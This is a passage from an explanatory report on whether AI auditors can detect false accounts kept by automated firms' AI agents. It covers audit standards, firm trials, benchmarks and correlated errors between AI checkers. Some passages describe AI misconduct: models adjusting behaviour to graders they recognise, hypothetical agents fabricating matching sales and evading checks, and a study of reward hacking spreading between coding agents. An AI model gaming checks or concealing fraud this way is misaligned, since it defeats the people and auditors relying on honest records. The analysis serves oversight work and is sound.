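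An agent might try to satisfy auditors even without training on audits. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after training on documents that described the grader's criteria. Auditing standards and textbooks are public, and models have probably trained on many of them. A model that had learned to satisfy graders might treat Pellworth's auditor as another grader, and it could already predict roughly which entries auditors test.

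The 9% figure is more encouraging. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. An agent like this might keep accurate books wherever it expected an auditor to check and reward accuracy. Auditors could vary what they test each year and keep their choice secret, so that the agent has to expect a check anywhere. They would still need to be able to recognise an accurate estimate, or the agent would gain nothing by producing one.

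Researchers could adapt the same method to bookkeeping by training one copy of an agent on documents saying that auditors check stock but not bad debts, and another on documents saying the opposite. They could then see whether each copy's errors shift to the item its documents say is unchecked. Telling the agent what the auditor will check would be easier but less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the instructions, some models recognised that they were being tested and gave the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

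## Can AI auditors detect false accounts?

An AI auditor is an AI system that does audit work on a company's accounts, with or without a human signing the result. It could read every invoice, contract and delivery note that Pellworth holds, which would take a human team far too long. Reading them all would expose many careless mistakes and clumsy frauds. But if Pellworth's agents invented a sale and produced a full set of documents for it, reading those documents would only confirm that they match each other.

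### How an audit gathers evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, describes the procedures auditors can use. The table applies them to the dairy's order for 40 pumps.

| Procedure | What the auditor would do | Could AI do it for every sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting documents | Read the order, invoice and delivery note | Yes, if they are electronic |
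| Recalculation | Check that 40 × $3,000 is $120,000 | Yes |
| Reperformance | Repeat Pellworth's own check of the invoice against the shipping record | Yes |
| Analytical procedures | See whether the year's sales fit the number of pumps made and the freight bill | Yes, for sales as a whole |
| Confirmation | Ask the dairy directly what it owes | Partly, because the customers have to reply |
| Inspecting assets | Count the pumps left in the warehouse | Only with cameras, robots or people on site |
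| Observation | Watch Pellworth carry out its own stock count | Only with cameras or people on site |
| Inquiry | Ask why the dairy got 120 days to pay | Yes, if someone or something can answer |

AI can therefore extend the paperwork to all 100,000 of Pellworth's invoices at little extra cost. The standard already lets auditors test every item instead of a sample, and it lists effective automation as one reason to do so. Under the standard, answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence on their own, so if Pellworth lost its staff, its auditor would lose leads and explanations more than proof.

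Suppose again that 200 of Pellworth's invoices are false. A random sample of 60 would probably miss them all. Software that compares every invoice with its shipping record would find all 200 if they had no shipping records, but none if the agents had forged a record for each. AS 1105 addresses this problem. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is considered more reliable than the company's own records, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is considered more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Auditors do not have to be experts in spotting forged documents, but they must investigate if a document looks suspicious.

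An AI procedure may cover every transaction but be less conclusive about each one than traditional work, according to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK. An auditor with 60 invoices to check can telephone all 60 customers, but an AI checking 100,000 will probably only compare two files.

### What the audit firms have tried

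The largest audit firms are moving from testing samples of transactions to testing all of them. According to *Audit's not-so-secret agents* (Alkan, 2026), EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, and in April 2026 EY gave part of this work to AI agents. The agents help to assign tasks and draft requests to clients, and EY planned to add evidence-gathering agents later that year. PwC Australia is piloting a system at five clients that can analyse complete sets of transactions, and wants to use it for all its clients by 2028.

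KPMG has run the most extensive publicly known test of AI auditors. In 2026, more than 100 of its agents audited a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London, while its accountants carried out the normal audit. The agents, which a team had built in four months, gathered data, analysed it, suggested next steps to each other and drafted conclusions, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times. A partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on it for its opinion on the company's accounts.

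Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the agents went much deeper than the accountants in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. A person had to step in once, when an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. As planned, people also set the agents' objectives, told them about the business and its previous audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. KPMG now plans to run up to 20 larger audits this way.

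All of this comes from KPMG, which hopes to sell AI-based audits and did not respond when ITPro asked for more details. Deeper analysis and better questions are promising, but they don't show how many misstatements were found or missed. That would have been hard to measure in this trial, because nobody knows how many misstatements the company's accounts contained. KPMG could get a better estimate by planting false sales in a copy of a client's books and giving the copy to both teams.

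Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, says the firm has also run several parallel audits to test AI extensively without relying on it. Repeated trials at different companies should reveal more than KPMG's single trial, especially if PwC publishes the cases in which the agents and the accountants disagreed.

Burnet also said that few companies have data "clean" enough for agents to work with. This may be less of a problem at an automated firm, where agents create the records in a consistent format from the start. But Pellworth's auditor would be wrong to treat this consistency as a sign that the records are genuine. Invented records are often very tidy because they lack the damage and mistakes found in real ones, such as a wrong date on an order.

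### Routine audit work with known answers

Researchers test AI auditors on invented companies because nobody knows the right answers for a real one. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) uses six fictional manufacturers and staffing companies, with an average of 179 files each. The researchers based some of the companies' features on statistics from real audits, protected so that nobody could identify the clients. AI agents had to complete workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record their checks and conclusions. The tasks are typical of junior auditors' work, such as tracing a sale to its order, invoice and shipping confirmation.

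A workpaper passed only if it met every criterion, about ten on average. The best of 11 models passed 69% of the time and passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks. If its failures had been random, it would have passed all eight on about 5% of the tasks (0.69⁸). So the model completes many tasks reliably and fails others repeatedly. Repeating the work would help with occasional slips but not with tasks the model consistently gets wrong.

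Several of the researchers work for Modus Audit, which supplied audit expertise for the benchmark. The tasks are easier than a real audit in one respect, because the researchers limited common errors and ambiguities in the clients' files. The agents also received an audit plan and a list of risks, so they did not have to decide where to look. A high score would therefore show that an agent could carry out Pellworth's audit plan, but not that it would notice a fraud the plan did not cover.

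### Errors planted in real statements

A checker can catch every error by calling all accounts false, so a test also needs accounts that are correct. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) used the income statements, balance sheets and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies in the S&P 500. Panda made copies of these and changed one figure in each by 0.5% to 20% or more. For example, if net income is raised on the income statement, it no longer matches net income on the cash flow statement. In the main comparison, models were given 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with an error, and were asked whether the figures were consistent.

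Nine of the 14 complete model runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean statements. Seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43. These models also flagged every false statement, but an investor would have learned nothing from their answers. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, flagged every false statement and no clean ones.

Part of Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score came from a flaw in the test. Increasing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stood out in a column of whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a real company would, the model caught 79% of the errors and still flagged none of the clean statements. No other model with a full set of results avoided false alarms, but the sample was only 43 statements, so the result is compatible with an actual false positive rate as high as 8%.

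Panda examined all 41 of GPT-4.1's false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless differences, not bad arithmetic. In Cisco's statements, for example, the model added up cash, stock and money owed by customers and got $18.2 billion. It flagged an error because the reported total for current assets was $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was in items such as prepaid expenses, which Panda's simplified version of the statements left out.

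The instructions probably made this worse, because they included a checklist of sums that add up only if the statement shows every item. Panda also wrote instructions that warn about missing items, but has not used them to compare the models. These false positive rates are therefore a poor guide to how models would do with complete accounts and better instructions. They do show that a model asked to look for errors can easily mistake missing information for an error.

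Ordinary software can also trade missed errors for false alarms. Panda's program checked 15 relationships that always hold, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It raised no false alarms but found only about half of the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including some that depend on items missing from the data, it caught every error but also flagged every clean statement. An auditor could use fixed rules for relationships that must hold exactly and an AI model for those that need judgement.

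### How often a warning is right

Most of an AI auditor's warnings, like agents' tips, can be wrong because most companies are honest. Suppose a regulator runs an AI auditor on 1,000 companies, 10 of which have misstated their accounts. The auditor catches 79% of the false accounts (its recall), as in the rounded test. It also wrongly flags 5% of the correct accounts (its false positive rate), a rate that the sample of clean statements is too small to rule out.

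correct warnings: 10 × 79% = 7.9

false alarms: 990 × 5% = 49.5

share of warnings that are correct: 7.9 ÷ 57.4 = 14%

So about 8 of 57 warnings, or 14%, are correct. If 100 of the companies had misstated their accounts instead of 10, the share would rise to 64%. With 10 misstated accounts and a false positive rate of 1%, it would be 44%. A developer who wants to make the warnings more useful should usually reduce false alarms first, since even detecting every false account would raise the share only from 14% to about 17%.

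The software still helps the regulator a lot, because the regulator can investigate 57 companies instead of 1,000 and expect to find 8 of the 10 false accounts. But staff who have just cleared seven innocent companies may give the eighth only a quick look. A company would also suffer if the regulator published its warnings before investigating them.

The same arithmetic applies inside a single company. If an AI auditor with these error rates checked Pellworth's 100,000 invoices, it would flag 158 of the 200 false ones and 4,990 genuine ones, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. *AuditCopilot* reports that the rule-based tests auditors now use also produce overwhelming numbers of false positives, and that language models did better than those tests on both artificial and real ledgers.

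Warnings can still be useful when 97% of them are wrong. If Pellworth's auditor investigated 60 of the flagged invoices, chosen at random, they would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one false invoice, compared with 11% for 60 chosen from the whole set. One confirmed fake would be enough to change the rest of the audit. These odds depend on false invoices differing from genuine ones in some way the software can detect.

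### Why consistent accounts can be false

Panda changed only one figure, so the financial statements contradicted themselves. A fraudster has no reason to do this. An invented sale is entered in the ledger as a debit and a credit, just like a real one, so the statements still add up. Better software will make a company's false accounts more consistent.

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that real frauds are often consistent in this way. It uses material from 84 cases in which the SEC had taken action over false accounts or similar misconduct. In one task, models judged whether passages from companies' original reports were misleading. All 294 passages were misleading; the best model, a version of Qwen, recognised 25% of them, and GPT-5.5 recognised 4%.

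The same model, GPT-5.5, had called all 43 of Panda's clean statements inconsistent. It flagged too many problems when it had a checklist and a page of figures, but hardly any when it had a few paragraphs of management's explanation. An audit firm therefore cannot assume that a model's error rate on one task will hold for another.

The 4% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because a paragraph that credits higher sales to strong demand contains no evidence about whether demand was strong. In another task, Liu and colleagues gave the models management's explanation together with the original and corrected figures, and every model recognised at least 97% of the explanations as misleading. All of these explanations were misleading too, so the test cannot show how many honest ones the models would have flagged. But the contrast is consistent with the idea that a model can do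 little without evidence from outside the explanation it is checking. An auditor would not have the corrected figures, because they are not issued until the following year.

### When two companies invent the same sale

A customer's confirmation doesn't help an auditor if the customer is part of the fraud. Suppose Pellworth's true profit is $18.2 million, short of the $20 million its bank loan requires. In December its agents record the sale of 2,000 pumps to Harnley, an automated maker of mining equipment, for $6 million. The pumps cost $4.2 million, so the sale adds $1.8 million to profit and brings it to $20 million.

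Harnley's agents record the purchase and a $6 million sale of pump designs to Pellworth. Pellworth books the designs as an asset and will write them off over ten years, so the cost barely affects its profit this year. Each company pays the other in full. No pumps leave the warehouse, and the designs are worthless. Both companies report $6 million of extra sales, and every record in one set of books has a matching record in the other.

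| Evidence | Who controls it | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, contracts and invoices | Pellworth and Harnley | Everything matches |
| Harnley's confirmation of the purchase | Harnley | Everything matches |
| Bank records | The banks | Real payments of $6 million in each direction |
| Delivery records requested from the carrier | The carrier | No delivery |
| A count at Pellworth's warehouse | The auditor | 2,000 more pumps than the books show |
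| A visit to Harnley's site | The auditor, if Harnley allows it | No pumps |

An AI auditor that only matched documents would approve the sale, even with complete access to both companies' files. Those files are the same whether or not there were any pumps, so no analysis of them can show which is true. Neither company controls the banks, but the banks' records show only that money moved, not what it paid for.

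Software could still notice that the same sum went out and came back within days. If the agents expected this, they could split the payments, vary the amounts or route some of the money through a third company. The physical evidence would be harder to fake. If each pump weighs 50 kilograms, the order weighs 100 tonnes and would fill about five lorries, whose drivers would buy fuel and pay tolls. To make the warehouse count match the accounts, the agents could pretend that Pellworth had made 2,000 more pumps than it did. They would then need suppliers to vouch for the extra metal and motors.

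Every new accomplice makes the fraud harder to keep consistent, at least while most companies are honest. In Critch's production web, where automated companies trade mainly with each other, the carrier and the metal supplier might be automated too. Their records would still be useful evidence if the two companies gained nothing from the lie. An auditor should be more worried if one developer's agents ran all four companies, or one owner controlled them.

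The fraud would be harder to detect if both companies sold software, because there would be no goods to weigh or count. The auditor would have to look for signs of use, for example by asking the cloud provider that hosts the software how often the customer logged in. Agents could fake logins too, but the auditor could check whether the customer's business changed in ways the software would explain.

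Logs of what agents do have a similar limit, even when someone else keeps them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) calls for records written by an independent system, such as an email gateway run by a different team. Pellworth has no other team, so an outside company would have to run the gateway. Even then, the gateway's records could prove that Harnley's order arrived on 14 December, but not that Harnley wanted any pumps.

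### Outside evidence that arrives through the company

Much of the evidence that auditors call external reaches them in files that the company supplies. The PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to cover information that the company received electronically from someone else, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. The paragraph applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

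The auditor must first understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. They must then either test whether the company altered the information or test the controls meant to keep it intact.

Auditors must check that their data is reliable even when software tests every transaction. In one example from PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), a company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank, converts it into another format and passes it to the auditor, whose software compares every settled sale with the feed. Because the feed has gone through the company's system, the auditor must also either compare a selection of payments with bank statements whose reliability the auditor has already checked, or test the controls over the feed.

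At Pellworth, 100,000 successful matches could all depend on one such file. If an agent had added invented payments to it, checking every sale would be no better than checking 60. The auditor's best option would be to get the file directly from the bank. Testing Pellworth's controls instead would be less reassuring, because agents run the controls and also create the records the controls are meant to protect.

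The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ) raised concerns about the rule in a July 2025 letter to the PCAOB, saying that informal discussions with the board's staff were not enough and asking for guidance or amendments. The PCAOB responded that September with an exception in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A* (2025). The board will not penalise an auditor for skipping the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has changed the information enough to make it unreliable. The auditor judges this from the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of other audit work.

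The staff's example of a remote possibility is a company with many small expenses, each backed by a supplier's invoice in PDF form. The risk is low, no single invoice matters much and the company stores the files as they arrive. This reasoning is sensible when a clerk would need weeks to change the files. An agent could take $200 off each of 10,000 invoices in minutes and add $2 million to Pellworth's profit, twice the auditor's threshold. The suppliers would still expect full payment, so the fraud would show up in the bank records or as unpaid debts, but the small size of each invoice would no longer be much reason to trust the invoices as a whole.

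Paragraph .10A covers only changes that the company makes. Harnley did send the order, and Pellworth's agents passed it on unchanged. The order would therefore meet the rule's requirements and still be false, and the auditor would need the carrier's records or the warehouse count to show that.

### Three ways an AI audit can go wrong

The FRC's March 2026 guidance covers auditors' own AI tools. The FRC developed it with a working group that included eight audit firms, according to its factsheet. The guidance is mainly for the people in those firms who build AI tools and write audit methods. It divides the risks to audit quality into deficient output, misused output and a method that does not comply with auditing standards.

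Output is deficient when the tool makes an error, for example by inventing a fact, leaving one out or reasoning badly. The error may result from what people give the tool. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads a memo from the previous year, and its outdated facts about the company lead the tool to focus on the wrong things. In another, a tool evaluates a company's controls one at a time and adds up the results, but nobody has asked it to look for weaknesses the controls share. That tool might well approve Pellworth's two-agent rule for large customer debts, even though both agents run on the same model.

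Small errors can also grow as agents pass work to each other. A system that repeatedly shortens its instructions to save space may even lose its original goal. Firms can test for such problems, but they usually cannot inspect the data the developer used to train the model.

People can misuse correct output. The FRC imagines a tool that searches contracts for leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor who mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contract may miss an obligation unrelated to leases. Similarly, a hurried auditor who sees a message that all of Pellworth's invoices match their shipping records might conclude that the sales took place, when the message only means that the documents agree.

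A non-compliant method is harder to notice, because the firm's approach can fail to produce the evidence that auditing standards require even when the tool works properly and staff use it exactly as instructed. The FRC thinks AI may increase this risk because it is difficult to compare the persuasiveness of an AI test with that of traditional work. It allows the AI test to be less persuasive, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the test shows and the whole audit meets the standards. It would even accept a tool that makes more mistakes if using it reduced the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion.

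That is a reasonable trade when AI adds to the evidence. An audit firm that checks all 100,000 invoices and still counts the pumps does a better audit than before, even if the software misreads a few hundred invoices. But counting pumps is slow, and a firm under pressure to cut its fees might decide that a complete match of electronic records makes the count unnecessary. It would then approve Pellworth's sale to Harnley even if its software made no errors and its staff interpreted every result correctly.

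## Who would check the AI auditors?

Suppose Pellworth's audit firm gives most of its work to AI agents. The agents might miss a false sale because they have the same weaknesses as the agents that recorded it. Or they might find the sale, but the firm might play it down to keep Pellworth as a client. A partner at the firm still has to sign the opinion, but the signature adds little assurance if the partner approves whatever the agents conclude.

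### When two checkers miss the same things

Suppose Pellworth's own monitoring agent checks every invoice, the auditor's agent checks them all again, and each misses 10% of the false ones. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they tend to miss the same invoices, their errors are correlated, and more false invoices get through:

share both miss = 0.1 × 0.1 + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9

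With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5.5%. The table shows what would happen to Pellworth's 200 false invoices.

| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | False invoices that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 |
| 1 | 10% | 20 |

The monitoring agent alone would let 20 through. An auditor whose errors were unrelated to the agent's would catch 18 of those, one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch 9, and one with identical errors would catch none.

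### How alike models' mistakes are

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges are more lenient toward models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, and nine models judged the answers without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Two models counted as similar if they gave the same answers more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

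The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Similar models were often more accurate too, which explains some of the correlation. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, 51% to 41%.

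An AI judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will mark that answer as right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this could happen. When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend across 130 models.

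These two studies used models that are now old, and some wrong answers would tempt anyone, including a human accountant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusted for such answers by estimating how likely other models were to choose each one. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), the average was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for those whose writing was least alike.

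Tieman and Markou used ordinary compression software to measure how similar two models' answers were. The software saves more space when two texts share patterns. An audit firm could do this without access to a model's inner workings. Comparing the answers' meanings didn't help, because shared errors were equally common whether or not the meanings were similar.

The problem could be worse for estimates that are forecasts, such as expected bad debts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the models' correlation must come from surprises no forecaster could have foreseen, and the human figures come from other research, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, if Pellworth's agents expect too few customers to default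 and the auditor's model makes the same mistake, the auditor's estimate will seem to confirm Pellworth's.

### Would a different model help?

An AI auditor should at least be a different model from the one that kept the books. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

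Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found more encouraging evidence on a task closer to auditing. Models judged whether a research report or a record of an agent's coding work met a stated requirement, in 2,458 cases that people had already labelled. The best models did about as well as the human labellers. The mistakes made by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding.

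If overlap means the mistakes both models made as a share of those either made, two checkers that each miss 10% and have an overlap of 20% would both miss about 3.3%. That is a third of what one checker misses, but more than three times the 1% that two independent checkers would both miss. Asking the same model repeatedly and taking the majority answer helped for the first three to five votes and then hardly at all, because more votes cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

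A second model also has to be good at the job. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code written by AI agents, half of it wrong. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. An audit firm that required approval from both a lenient model and a strict one would mostly get the strict model's false alarms. The reviewers had little information beyond the code. They might do better with more evidence, as an auditor might with the carrier's records as well as the invoice.

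Using a different model is therefore worthwhile but solves only part of the problem. A warehouse count or a phone call to the dairy probably adds more, because neither depends on how anyone trained a language model. The firm should also keep its choice of model secret, because otherwise Pellworth's agents could practise on it.

### When one agent sees another cheat

Agents can also learn bad behavior from each other while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which correct code would fail one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

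When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a lot, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, although the record nearly always showed it as rejected. They may have used the rejected code as an example of how to pass the test.

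The reviewer, whose job is closest to an auditor's, did well. The agents that copied each other are more like the junior staff who fill in workpapers. Audit teams often start from the previous year's papers. Suppose last year an agent marked Pellworth's sales as "agreed to delivery note" without opening the notes, and a partner approved the paper. This year's agents might treat the shortcut as normal practice.

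Nobody has tested this on audits, and Vaid's tasks were unusual because no honest solution could pass, whereas an auditor's agent can usually do the check honestly, for example by opening the delivery note. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents whose first problem had an empty record. These results suggest that an audit firm could use fresh agents for each part of the audit and keep rejected work out of the shared file.

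Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one set of teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, so it is best to warn agents before anyone accepts a cheat.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor is independent if it has no interests or ties that would bias its judgement of the company. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives audit firms a reason to please them. In the United States, a committee of directors chooses the auditor at listed companies, so that executives do not pick the people who check their work. But Pellworth's directors usually approve what the agents propose, so the agents could in effect choose their own auditor.

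Strong evidence on changing who chooses the auditor comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the two-year study, which was run with the state's environmental regulator at 473 plants. About half of the plants went on hiring auditors as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

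Under the usual system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

The experiment shows that private auditors can become much more honest when the company they audit no longer controls their income and someone checks their results. Because it changed several things at once, it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

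### Assigning AI auditors at random

AI would make some of this design cheaper. Companies dislike changing auditors partly because new staff need time to learn the business, but AI auditors could read Pellworth's records quickly. A regulator could wait until Pellworth had closed its books, then pick an audit firm and a model at random from an approved list, so that Pellworth's agents would not know in advance which model's weaknesses to exploit. The regulator could also rerun parts of the audit with another model, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the measurements.

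Repeating an audit is less conclusive than repeating a pollution reading, though, because no instrument can measure profit the way one in a chimney measures emissions. Someone could recount Pellworth's pumps, but the true level of its bad debts becomes clear only later. A regulator that wanted to pay auditors for accuracy would have to wait for such results or test the auditors on errors it had planted itself.

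The audit firm that sets up the model gains from the audit fee, though the model itself does not. If most of the software's warnings about Pellworth's invoices are false alarms, the firm has a good reason to make the software less sensitive. But it might also do so to avoid losing Pellworth as a client if Pellworth complains about the questions. Assigning auditors centrally and fixing their fees would remove that second motive, though a fixed fee could also tempt the firm to do less work.

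Assigning audit firms at random would not remove every conflict of interest. A developer that supplied models to both Pellworth and its auditor would lose business if the audit showed that Pellworth's model invents sales. Changing the audit firm would not help if every audit firm used the same developer, so the regulator would need to assign the developer as well.

Several companies may also share the work, making it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warns that traditional audit firms' standard methods, chains of subcontractors and tight deadlines could weaken the audits of online platforms envisaged in new European and British laws. Audits of company accounts could have a similar problem if one company trained the model, another adapted it for auditing and a third signed the opinion.

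### When the auditor gives advice

An AI that reads all of Pellworth's invoices will find things unrelated to misstatements, such as a supplier that charges too much for valves, and Pellworth would probably like to know about them. On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance on passing on such insights and on giving companies access to the auditor's technology. According to *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026), the guidance explains how existing ethical rules apply and adds no new ones.

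The risk to an auditor's independence is greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit, according to Umesh (2026) in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*. If the auditor finds a serious weakness in how Pellworth approves customer credit, auditing standards require it to tell the board, and doing so does not threaten its independence. A monthly report on valve prices is more like consulting. If Pellworth's agents routinely followed the report, the auditor would be helping to run the company and might later have to judge the results of its own advice.

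The guidance also warns auditors about sharing insights from technology that the company lacks, because the auditor may seem to be showing off the technology as a "basis for winning future work". The temptation to do this could grow as AI makes more insights available at little cost. The guidance does not require auditors to document a formal assessment of each insight, so it relies largely on the firm to notice when it has gone from helping the company to selling to it.

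Giving an automated firm access to its auditor's tools would create another problem, even if the auditor weren't trying to sell anything. Pellworth's agents could adjust draft entries until the tool flagged nothing, much as companies can test draft filings on software similar to what their investors use. The auditor would then learn very little from a clean result. An audit firm that wants to share a tool with clients should use a different one for the audit.

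### When human review becomes a formality

Regulators expect a person to answer for the result of an audit. The FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, said its role is "not to regulate algorithms" but to regulate the people accountable for them, according to City AM's *AI will not replace auditors' judgment, says regulator chief*. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse toezichthouder* (2026) reports that the FRC's March 2026 guidance names uncritical acceptance of AI results as a risk.

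Auditors do not always accept evidence from AI. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimate, telling some that it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those told it came from AI proposed smaller corrections to the estimate. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and auditors may trust AI more now.

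People can also rely on AI too much, particularly when it is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI, apparently because they paid less attention. Audit partners who have read hundreds of correct workpapers may well become less attentive too.

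A partner could trust the AI too little in some cases and too much in others. The partner would be tempted to question it when it reports that Pellworth has understated its bad debts, because accepting this means arguing with the client, and to trust it when it reports that everything matches, because the partner can then sign and move on. Both mistakes would make the partner more likely to approve false accounts.

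Audit firms have limited knowledge of how well their tools work in practice. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) looked at how the six largest UK firms certify automated tools before auditors use them. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended, for example by comparing its output with the expected result, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked how many teams used a tool, usually for licensing. Only two firms stated a tool's limits on their certification forms, while others put them in training material that auditors might not reread.

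The firms told the FRC that their procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI and that they planned to change them. They said this in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, so their procedures may have improved since. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that inspections lag firms' use of AI by about a year, and that the FRC planned to review generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026.

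### Signing for work nobody could repeat

A person who took five minutes to check each of Pellworth's 100,000 invoices would need more than 8,300 hours, or four to five years of full-time work, so no partner could repeat the check. But partners already sign off on work they could not do themselves, such as an actuary's valuation of pension promises. They check the actuary's qualifications, data and assumptions, and whether the result fits the rest of the accounts.

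Partners can do some of this with AI. They can find out where the data came from, make sure someone counted the pumps and read how the team dealt with the warnings. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* confirms that the human auditor is still ultimately responsible. Partners, unlike a model, can be fined or lose their licences, which gives them a good reason to ask these questions.

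Audit partners cannot learn much by rechecking a sample of the AI's work. Suppose the software passes 95,000 invoices and 20 of them are false. A partner who rechecks 300 at random has about a 6% chance of picking at least one false invoice. If the audited company's agents forged the supporting documents well, the partner would probably pass that invoice too. So a partner can take responsibility for how the firm did the audit, but needs other evidence of how often the software is wrong.

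### What planted errors would add

The most direct way to test an AI auditor is to plant false entries in a copy of the books and count how many it finds. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) did this on a small scale. GPT-4 was good at noticing that financial statements did not match the underlying transactions, but identified the type of error only about half the time. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the method would work with any model.

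Suppose a firm plants 100 false invoices in a copy of Pellworth's books, and the AI finds 90. Its true detection rate for invoices like these is probably between 82% and 95%. If the AI found another 180 false invoices that nobody had planted, the firm could estimate that Pellworth had about 200 of its own (180 ÷ 0.9) and that about 20 were still hidden. This estimate works only if the unplanted invoices are as easy to find as the planted ones, and agents trying to avoid detection would make theirs harder to find.

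The planted errors should therefore include some that reading alone would not reveal. A tester could invent a sale like Pellworth's to Harnley, with perfect documents and a real customer who agrees to confirm it. An AI auditor would pass the test only if it asked the carrier or had someone count the pumps.

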